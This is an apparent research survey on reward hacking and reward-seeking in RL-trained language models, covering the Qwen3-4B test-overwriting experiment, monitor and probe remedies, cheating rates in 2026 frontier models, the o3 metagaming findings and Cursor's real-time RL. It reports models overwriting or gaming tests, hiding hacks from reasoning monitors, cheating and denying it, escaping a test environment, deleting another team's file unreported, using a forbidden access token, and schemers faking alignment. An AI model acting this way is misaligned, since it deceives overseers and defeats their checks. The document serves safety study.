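In *Steering RL Training*, researchers followed a hack from its first appearance. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The environment checked each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), which the model's own code could overwrite. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could overwrite it.

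Before training, the model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09 per cent of its answers. Within 80 to 100 updates of 256 rollouts each, hacks outnumbered honest solutions in every run. After 200 updates, the model hacked 79 per cent of the test problems. In another 14 per cent it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the function anyway.

We can work out how strong the reinforcement was from the earlier estimate of how many rollouts a rare strategy needs. The hack started at 0.09 per cent of answers and took off after about 23,000 rollouts, which implies that its probability grew by only about 5 per cent each time it appeared. With the same reinforcement, an exploit that started at one in a million answers would have needed about 80,000 updates instead of 90. The hack spread quickly because the starting model already tried it about once in every 1,100 answers.

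An easy exploit can close the gap to the maximum reward after very little training. A whole run took 12 GPU-hours (three hours on four GPUs), roughly 1/8,000 of what R1-Zero's RL used. Raising the frequency of overwriting from 0.09 to 93 per cent requires a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats, about the same as picking the best of 1,400 samples. Yet the model was close to the optimization limit for these problems, because at least 93 per cent of its answers would have earned the full reward for correctness.

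This result favours the easy-flaw explanation, at least for flaws like this one. The researchers wanted a loophole that a small model would discover without being told about it, so the experiment can't show how common such loopholes are in commercial training. The result also gives some support to the strong-optimization explanation, because hacking kept growing after the model discovered the loophole, and towards the end of some runs the model began to stop solving the problems.

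In the final tests, the researchers drew the function's name from a list of ten alternatives, and the model still overwrote the function. Some of its replacements did nothing, while others checked only the easiest cases or contained wrong tests that matched its own wrong answer. Renaming the function after training would not have fixed the environment. When the researchers closed the loophole before training, the model hacked about 0 per cent of the time after the same number of updates.

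### Before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models, each a model before RL and the version after it. RL raised the hacking rate in all four, by 32 to 170 per cent of its starting value. The smallest increase was in the Olmo 3 pair, whose starting model had already learned from reasoning written by two RL-trained models. The next smallest, 56 per cent, was from DeepSeek-V3 to R1.

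R1 was trained with little RL by current standards, so reward hacking can rise substantially without a large amount of RL. With only two checkpoints per pair, we can't tell whether the increase came early or late in training, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave that question for future work.

The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Many of the models' training tasks involved coding, so the models may have learned similar exploits during training. They may also have learned a general style of reasoning that leads to hacking, even if nothing they did in training was a hack. The researchers could not distinguish these possibilities because they had no access to the training rollouts.

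Some of the increase is due to capability. Before RL, in complicated settings such as data entry, the models often couldn't get far enough to hack. Giving a model more tokens to reason with makes it more capable without changing its weights. All six models tested hacked more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model hacked less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount.

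The evidence on model size is thin. The two models that Gao and colleagues compared exploited a learned reward model about equally, but neither could have planned an attack on it, as larger agents can. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Random exploration would almost never produce such a long sequence of successful steps. The incident is strong evidence that capability can make possible exploits that trial and error would miss, but it is little evidence of how often capable models use them.

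### What remedies achieved

*Steering RL Training* compared several remedies for reward hacking, mostly in sets of three runs. Most of the remedies relied on a monitor that flagged hacks during training. In one version, the penalty for a flagged answer equaled the reward for a correct one. In another, called screening, the training program left flagged answers out of the update.

| Training of Qwen3-4B, 200 updates | Answers that hacked afterwards |
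|---|---|
| No loophole | about 0% |
| Loophole, no remedy | 79% |
| Loophole, screening with a perfect monitor | 0.9% |
| Loophole, penalty with a perfect monitor | about 0% |
| Loophole, monitor with 90% accuracy | 15% |
| Loophole, penalty with a probe | 0% |

Screening let a little hacking through even with a perfect monitor. Correct answers that also overwrote the function did not count as hacks, so training kept rewarding overwriting. Penalizing hacks seems to have curbed overwriting as well.

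Real monitors make mistakes, and a short calculation shows why these matter more on difficult problems. Suppose the monitor judges each answer correctly with probability $a$, and the model solves a given problem honestly with probability $s$. A hack always earns 1 before the penalty, so its average reward is $1-a$. An honest attempt earns $s-(1-a)$, because the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. Honest work therefore pays better only if

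$$s > 2(1-a)$$

If the monitor is 90 per cent accurate, hacking still earns more reward on any problem that the model solves less than 20 per cent of the time, and at 70 per cent accuracy that threshold rises to 60 per cent. Unlimited training against either monitor would produce a model that works honestly on easy problems and hacks hard ones, provided it can tell them apart. In the experiment, only one run with the 90 per cent monitor learned to hack, which accounts for the average of 15 per cent. The others might have learned to hack with longer training.

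The probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, did better than this formula predicts. It was only 80 per cent accurate during training, yet no run with the penalty learned to hack. The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally common, but a monitor that wrongly flags many honest answers and misses few hacks gives hacking less of an advantage. The researchers suggest that the probe may also have responded to early signs of hacking. The model did learn to exploit flaws in some of the other monitors, so a monitor can become part of the proxy reward.

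A different approach, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that presents the hack as acceptable, then removes it afterwards. Ideally, the model associates hacking with the instruction and stops when it is gone. The protection was modest and varied a lot between runs. Anthropic had more success with the related aim of keeping hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, using inoculation during RL in a larger model.

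Changing the prompt after training can also reduce hacking. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't complete, hacking in that setting fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 per cent. A direct instruction not to use the exploit almost eliminated hacking in the sales setting but had less effect in programming, and users would rarely know which exploit to forbid. Hacking rose or fell sharply while the weights stayed the same, which is the more important point for measuring optimization.

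### A penalty that hid the hacking

Some remedies can reduce the hacking that developers see without reducing how much occurs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

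Over the run, language about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the amount of hacking language stayed roughly constant.

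If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10 per cent. A developer who judged the run by searching the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon itself rarely tried to game its grading during training, but did so in some cases.

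### Did hacking fall as reinforcement learning grew?

Reward hacking showed little sign of declining in mid-2026. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

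GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

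A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

By December, the best models looked very different. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, scores 20 models for reward hacking in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

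| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest scores. These results are evidence against a simple version of the capability explanation, since some of the most capable models cheated least. They also don't fit the idea that hacking rises with RL compute. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai were among the worst, and Z.ai has almost certainly used much less RL than OpenAI, because its budget for R&D compute has been far smaller.

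Hacking probably fell at OpenAI and Anthropic during the second half of 2026, while RL compute was generally rising. But METR, the UK institute and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions in their tests, so their rates aren't comparable. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports a more direct comparison from Anthropic's own alignment test, in which Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries 85 per cent less often than Opus 5, released two months earlier. Anthropic hasn't said how much RL either model received.

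Even if the fall is real, it would not mean that the newer models are further from the optimization limit. Once developers repair the reward in the toy coding task, a model trained to the limit never hardcodes, and a model that has barely begun training does so only about 1 per cent of the time. The Qwen experiment shows the same thing with a real network. All its runs had 200 updates, but hacking afterwards ranged from about 0 to 79 per cent depending on the loophole and the monitor.

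Developers also select which models to release. Last Week in AI cites a report that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after testers found more deception and a tendency to act without permission. So GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a low score, comes from a series with at least one rejected model. OpenAI has also disclosed nine incidents of misaligned behaviour by its models, most of them during RL training. In one, an internal model working on a mathematics problem used a private access token to look at another team's work after staff had twice told it to work only locally.

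Finally, a low measured rate may mean that a model hides its cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because more serious tendencies would probably have been visible too. It warned that a sharp fall in misbehaviour in later models could be more concerning, since they might have learned to evade detection. The Google run shows that training pressure can produce this effect without anyone intending it. Outside testers can't easily rule out hidden cheating without deep access to a company's internal systems.

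An exploit's rarity before RL would be a better gauge of optimization strength than how often the trained model uses it. Researchers could sample the starting model many times on the same tasks and count how often the exploit appears. If it appears once in a thousand attempts, as in the Qwen experiment, a short run can make it common. If it never appears in a million attempts, either the run explored very widely or the model became able to work the exploit out. Only wide exploration would be evidence of strong optimization, so researchers would also need to check what else the model had learned.

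### The case for less reinforcement learning

*We need to RL less* argues that developers should respond to reward hacking by using less RL. It claims that training pushes so hard on coding and other skills that it removes the habits that would otherwise restrain a model, leaving only the drive to complete its task to the grader's satisfaction. It particularly blames the practice of choosing tasks that a model usually fails in one attempt but can solve at least once in 64. The essay suggests choosing tasks that the model solves in about four attempts, and giving up the last few per cent of performance. It also proposes using as little RL as possible on the largest model and leaving programming to smaller, heavily trained specialist models.

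Anthropic researchers have labelled one pattern of internal activity "desperation". It appears when a model repeatedly fails at a task that seems impossible, and it is functionally linked to reward hacking. If most RL tasks are nearly impossible for the model, the pattern may be active through much of training. Whether this produces a lasting tendency to hack is speculative.

Even without that mechanism, models have an incentive to hack hard tasks. A hack earns more reward than honest work if it succeeds more often, so it has to work more than a quarter of the time on a task where honest work succeeds one time in four, but only more than one time in 64 on a task where honest work succeeds that rarely. With the 90 per cent monitor, honest work earns more reward than a reliable hack on the easier tasks and less on the harder ones. This supports using easier tasks or better monitors more than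 it supports doing less RL in total, because a long run on easy, well-checked tasks would not create the same incentive.

The main objection in the comments is the loss of capability. One commenter had asked Claude Fable how an obscure feature of a video game worked. The model found nothing written about it, so it downloaded 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled code and worked out the answer from that. The commenter thought people would be unwilling to give up this kind of persistence. Another asked what would make up for the lost ability. The author hoped that less hacking would itself make models useful enough to compensate, but did not know whether it would.

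Easier tasks would also waste fewer rollouts. If the model solves a task a quarter of the time, 90 per cent of groups of eight rollouts will contain both successes and failures. If it solves the task one time in 64, only 12 per cent will. The model may still learn more from each success on a harder task, because those successes reward strategies that it seldom uses.

A commenter illustrated the trade-off with invented numbers. If each hard task added ten times as much capability as an easy one but a hundred times as much misalignment, a developer could use ten times as many easy tasks and reach the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. The commenter asked whether anyone had compared the two kinds of task. Developers could do so by training one copy of a model on easy tasks and another on hard tasks until both were equally capable, then testing each for reward hacking.

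## Does more reinforcement learning make a model pursue reward itself?

Reward hacking doesn't show that a model pursues reward. A coding model can hardcode test answers out of habit, without representing a grader, just as it can write good code without considering its score. A reward-seeking model infers what its grader rewards and acts on that. The two kinds of model can behave identically in training, but they behave differently when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, or when there is no grader.

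### Reasoning about reward during o3's training

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a paper on training models not to scheme. *Physics of RL* (2026), by one of the researchers on that paper, cites its appendix for examples of reward-seeking reasoning that emerged without anyone deliberately introducing it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks a broader category, *metagaming*, through part of the RL run that produced o3, before any safety training. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. It includes more than reward-seeking because a model can think about its grader and still do what the user asked.

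Although the run contained no alignment tasks, the model became more likely to write during alignment tests that it might be in one. It did so in 2 per cent of attempts at first and 20.6 per cent later. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of some private survey answers, and the board could deny the model upgrades. One late checkpoint considered what to tell the board "to maximize final reward".

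On a test about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Incentives did matter. The model's remarks about being in an evaluation became much more common over the run when a high quiz score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare throughout, so tracking hacking rates would not have revealed these changes.

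Later alignment training had uneven effects. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming on the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent, and on the quiz it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. For the log test, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had just stopped writing down its metagaming.

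### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, because the model can act on what it has learned about graders without mentioning them, or mention them and then do something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues instead tested whether behaviour changes when beliefs about the grader change, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

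The documents describe two parties with opposite preferences because, in early trials that described only one, models assumed that the other parties shared its preference. Even a model trying to serve its users would therefore have changed its behaviour. Putting the information in the prompt doesn't work well either, since capable models often recognize it as a test.

Højmark and colleagues then gave the copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish only by breaking the promise. They did this for an early and a late checkpoint from the o3 run.

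| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what the documents said about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave the same pattern.

A larger experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to each of the other three. The pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The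 increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and mixed on the other two.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one of the style choices, this training had raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The documents never mention editing test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than that trick.

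The evidence that reward-seeking grows during RL comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training. A LessWrong commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggested that safety training might have made OpenAI's leadership more influential, and that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an odd thing for a model to take seriously. The commenter also quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of graders. Its reward fell, but the changes were mainly in style and presentation, and no serious misbehaviour appeared. A model can respond to its grader in many small ways without having reward as its overriding aim.

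### Which motivations can the same training favour?

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the *behavioral selection model* to explain how such motivations gain influence. It treats a trained system as a collection of patterns of thought, each with some influence over the system's behaviour. As in Turner's account, reward strengthens the patterns that produced the rewarded behaviour. Predicting which patterns will last means working out what behaviour each would produce and how much that behaviour would increase the pattern's own influence.

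Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for scoring well with a reward model, and one of the tests expects a wrong answer. An agent that cared only about correct code would fail that test, but a reward-seeker would pass it. A *schemer*, which has some long-term aim and scores well to survive training and pursue that aim later, would also pass. So would an agent with two narrower drives, to pass every test and to write what the reward model scores highly. The last three agents earn the same reward, so distinguishing between them requires other considerations.

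Training on a wide range of tasks favours general motives, because a narrow drive gives no guidance on an unfamiliar task, while a reward-seeker can work out what the task rewards. A schemer also has a general motive, but it needs an extra step of reasoning to get from its long-term aim to scoring well now. Redwood Research suggests that this step might fade because it never changes what the model does in training. However, some people think schemers are more likely because there are many more possible long-term aims than ways of wanting reward.

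Redwood Research uses *fitness-seeker* as a wider term for a system that aims at reward or at something closely tied to its own selection. One kind cares only about the reward that follows its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the attempt, this kind behaves exactly like a system that cares about reward over the whole attempt. Another kind, an *influence-seeker*, wants to be the system that does the work after release, and will give up reward to become that system.

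An *honest test* could distinguish some of these. Developers would offer a model full control over its own training in a sealed environment and truthfully tell it so. A pure reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if that means it will never be released. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, to avoid being noticed. If developers train away every reward-seeker they catch, the remaining models may be the ones that know how to pass the test.

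Such tests may be hard to interpret. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports on a model that, before its alignment training, responded to almost any question about reward with long speculation about what its testers wanted it to think. Those responses could support nearly any interpretation of its motives. The motives themselves may not be clear-cut either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking but still somewhat incoherent.

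### Why variety could matter more than length

*Physics of RL* turns part of this argument into equations. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If $p$ is the share of the first kind, the expected reward in one training environment is

$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where $s_R$ is the average reward when the model reasons about reward. $s_L$ is its *local skill*, the average reward it earns otherwise, using whatever habits work in that environment. RL can improve all three quantities.

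Suppose that $p$ is 1 per cent, $s_R$ is 0.9 and $s_L$ is 0.5, so the expected reward is 0.504. Reward-seeking is much the better strategy, but the model hardly ever uses it. As with the hardcoding probability in the first toy coding task, let each quantity depend on an underlying parameter through the function $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the expected reward with respect to each parameter is then:

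- for reward-seeking, $p(1-p)(s_R-s_L) = 0.0040$
- for skill when reward-seeking, $p\,s_R(1-s_R) = 0.0009$
- for local skill, $(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L) = 0.2475$

A gradient step of size 1 raises local skill from 0.5 to 0.56 but raises the share of reward-seeking only from 1 to 1.004 per cent. Reward-seeking's advantage shrinks as local skill improves and is gone when local skill reaches 0.9. By then, the share of reward-seeking has risen to only 1.02 per cent. Training for longer wouldn't raise it further, because local skill keeps improving and overtakes reward-seeking.

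Now suppose there are $N$ environments with the same starting values. Thinking about the grader is useful in all of them, so assume each update to that habit carries over fully to the others, while local skills don't carry over. Reward-seeking then grows $N$ times as fast, and each local skill improves at the same rate as before. For simplicity, we hold $s_R$ at 0.9.

| Environments | Share of reward-seeking when local skill reaches 0.9 |
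|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 20 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 60 | 88% |
| 100 | almost 100% |

Reward-seeking that starts at 1 per cent of rollouts reaches half of them at about 58 environments. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, this takes about 570. *Physics of RL* likewise finds that the number of environments needed forms roughly a straight line when plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales. The thresholds of 58 and 570 would be lower if $s_R$ also improved and higher if the habit carried over only partly. If local skills carried over as fully as the habit does, more environments would only speed up learning, and reward-seeking would again end near 1 per cent.

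Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if it improves much faster with practice than local skill does. But *Physics of RL* says that reward-seeking need not develop even in infinitely long runs, because a model could in principle memorize a good action for every training environment. This is a problem for any limit argument that relies only on training length. On this account, reward-seeking could stay rare in a long run on a few kinds of task but become dominant in a shorter run on many kinds.

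The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. It treats each rollout as either reward-seeking or not, assumes that better local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker, adds the transfer between environments linearly, and trains on all environments at once. Real training usually moves from easier tasks to harder ones, though the author found that ordering made little qualitative difference.

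Readers of the essay raised other difficulties. One pointed out that its equations ignore the training needed to learn a skill. If reward-seeking works only when the model already has the local skill, training might do better to develop only the local skill. But one general skill could take less training than a hundred local ones, which would favour reward-seeking even more than the equations suggest. Another reader thought that drives specific to a context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. Usefulness across environments also can't define reward-seeking, because arithmetic is useful almost everywhere and isn't reward-seeking.

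Even if variety does produce reward-seeking, it takes a further argument to show that the system would seize control of its scoring. The essay's definition of a reward-seeker covers any system that thinks about the grading process and then optimizes for it, and the author says that such a system could also behave perfectly well. For example, an agent whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count might plan far ahead to force up those numbers, or it might plan to tamper with the reward signal itself. Both are bad, but only in the second case is the agent trying to control how it is scored.

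### The persona selection model

That calculation depends heavily on the starting probability of reward-seeking, which comes from whatever happened before RL. To predict text well, a pretrained model has to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training mostly refines one of these characters, the Assistant. When training reinforces an answer, the Assistant becomes more like a character who would give that answer. On this view, we can predict what training will do by asking what the reinforced behaviour implies about a person.

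This explains some puzzling results. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevents this, presumably because following an instruction isn't evidence of malice. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may find features left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

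On this account, RL that rewards gaming a test would make the Assistant more like a person who games tests. Such a character might think about graders constantly, as an anxious student does. But it would still be a recognizable character whose other traits we could predict from knowing similar people, and it would have no separate underlying drive towards reward.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* expresses confidence that playing a character learned in pretraining is an important part of how current assistants behave, but doubts that this is the whole explanation or that it will stay accurate. Post-training might also give a system goals beyond the character's. Longer and more intensive post-training could make systems less like the characters learned in pretraining. Anthropic notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and expects it to keep growing.

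Some details of the o3 run fit this doubt. OpenAI looked for signs that the model had taken on a malicious character and found none, even though the model often took misaligned actions. Its reasoning also drifted from ordinary usage, as initially rare words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to oversight outside the task. That doesn't sound much like a character from pretraining, but the evidence isn't decisive. A character obsessed with its score need not be malicious, and odd vocabulary can develop without any change in motive.

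### How to tell these accounts apart

One way to compare the accounts is to measure sensitivity to the grader at successive checkpoints. If RL selects for reward-seeking, sensitivity should keep growing as training continues, perhaps slowly at first and then quickly, as in the toy model. If RL mostly refines a character, sensitivity should stabilize once that character has formed, and it should depend strongly on the model's initial character. The o3 results fit continued growth better, but four checkpoints can't show whether sensitivity would have levelled off later. It would help to repeat the measurement after safety training, and on models deliberately given different characters before RL.

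The o3 comparison can't test the effect of environment variety, because its checkpoints differ in how long the model had trained. Testing that would require training copies of one model for the same number of updates on different numbers of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes a small-scale version in which researchers first fine-tune a model so that it sometimes reasons about reward, then run RL on single environments and on groups of them. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate when there are more environments. Researchers could also measure how well reward-seeking and the local skills each carry over to environments left out of training, since the result depends most on the assumption about this transfer.

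Changing the reward would give the most direct evidence about a model's motives. If developers altered the scoring rule on a familiar task and left clues to the change, a reward-seeker that noticed the clues should behave differently on its next attempt, before any update to its weights. Narrower drives should persist until further training weakens them. An honest character should keep its promise even if the new rule rewards breaking it. The late o3 checkpoint behaved more like the reward-seeker when Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs, though a schemer that wanted to survive training would have done the same. They are unsure how long their method will work, because a more capable model might realize that someone had planted the beliefs and suppress the behaviour that would reveal its preferences.

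## Does learning after deployment remove the stopping point?

An ordinary training run ends at or before release, and developers give users a final checkpoint whose weights no longer change. In *continual learning*, a system's experience after release makes lasting changes to its weights or stored memory. Such a system has no final checkpoint, so the budgets and deadlines that end other runs may not end its training. Whether it gets closer to the optimization limit depends on which parts of it change, where the reward comes from and how often developers start again with a new model.

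### What can change after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) classifies systems by where they keep what they learn. Any chatbot adapts to what it has read in the current conversation, but loses this adaptation when the conversation ends. A system with memory writes to an external store, such as a file of notes, and reads it back in later sessions while its weights stay fixed. Other systems change their weights in response to experience. The paper doesn't count retraining for a new version, because the developer decides when it happens, but retraining is another way for experience with users to reach a model's weights.

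| Form | What lasts | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Records that the system reads in later sessions | In wide use |
| Periodic retraining on user data | New weights, released as a new version | In commercial use |
| Frequent updates to one shared model | New weights every few hours | In commercial use at Cursor |
| Weights that change as the model works | New weights, possibly different for each user | Research |

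In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described continual learning at scale as some way off for frontier models. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues still called weight changes after deployment a research topic. Cursor's Composer model is a partial exception, because Cursor can replace its weights several times a day, though they stay fixed during a conversation.

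Periodic retraining can use a great deal of user data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together, partly on trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents work with code. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it was SpaceXAI's first release since buying Cursor.

Memory can spread an exploit without any training. In RL, a rare strategy becomes common only after many rollouts. But if one agent finds such a strategy and records it in a file that other agents read, they can all use it in their next session. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives coding agents that share an instruction file as an early example. Developers can at least read a file and delete a line from it, but as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's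 weights.

Stored notes could also change an agent's goals without reward playing any part. Suppose an agent finds that its instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest conflict, and decides that one of them takes priority. Without memory, that decision would be gone by the next session, but stored notes can make it last and spread to other agents. We can't use a limit argument to predict this kind of change from the reward alone, because the decision wasn't selected for its score.

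### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor mostly trains Composer in simulated coding environments. These can closely imitate a user's computer, but imitating the user is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training on real sessions instead. Cursor first used this method on Tab, its autocomplete model.

Each cycle begins with the checkpoint that users currently have. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses those to update the weights. It then runs the updated model through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

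Because the cycle is short, the model learns from sessions that it or a very close version of it produced. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older sessions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

They report an A/B test in which real-time RL improved Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
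| Latency | −10.3% |

The gains in quality are modest and reported without error ranges. The first two measures also resemble the user responses that produce the reward, so they are not a fully independent check. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same weakness.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor calls the method inefficient because chips sit idle for long periods and each update has to be large. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, adds that a simulated task can have 16 or 128 attempts to compare, while a user's request has only one. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent rate. If Cursor can compare many attempts at the same request, the variance in success around that request's average is 0.09.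 With one attempt per request and no other measure of difficulty, Cursor can only compare each result with the overall average of 50 per cent. The variance is then 0.25, so equal precision takes nearly three times as many attempts.

Users also won't give useful feedback on a bad model, so Composer has to be good before real-time RL can begin. Dzhulgakov describes the method as a small addition to earlier training, though Cassano hopes it will one day contribute more.

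Frequent deployment does not necessarily mean fast optimization. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 checkpoints a year, so at one update per cycle, matching the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training would take almost six years. The step counts aren't strictly comparable, because the updates in these cycles use large batches.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer learned two ways to exploit this system. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

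In the basic policy gradient formula, discarding a rollout has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An honest attempt with a chance $s$ of success earns $2s-1$ on average, so a broken call, whose rollout is discarded, does better whenever $s$ is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this simplified version, a broken call then earns −1, so any honest attempt with some chance of success does better on average.

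In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it can't lose reward for code it hasn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

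One possible correction is to charge a small amount $c$ for each question. If a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1, asking then pays only when

$$s < \frac{1-c}{2}$$

If the penalty for asking is 0.6, the best policy is to ask when an edit has less than a 20 per cent chance of being good. If the penalty is 0.2, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. Each time developers revise the reward, they also change the policy that further training approaches.

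Both exploits, like the LeetCode loophole, required little exploration because coding models already make some broken calls by accident and ask some questions for good reasons.

### Hacks that users like

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time RL gives a model more to exploit, because data collection and scoring both become part of what it optimizes against. But they argue that cheating will be harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code are less forgiving. Each attempted hack then reveals a flaw to fix. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

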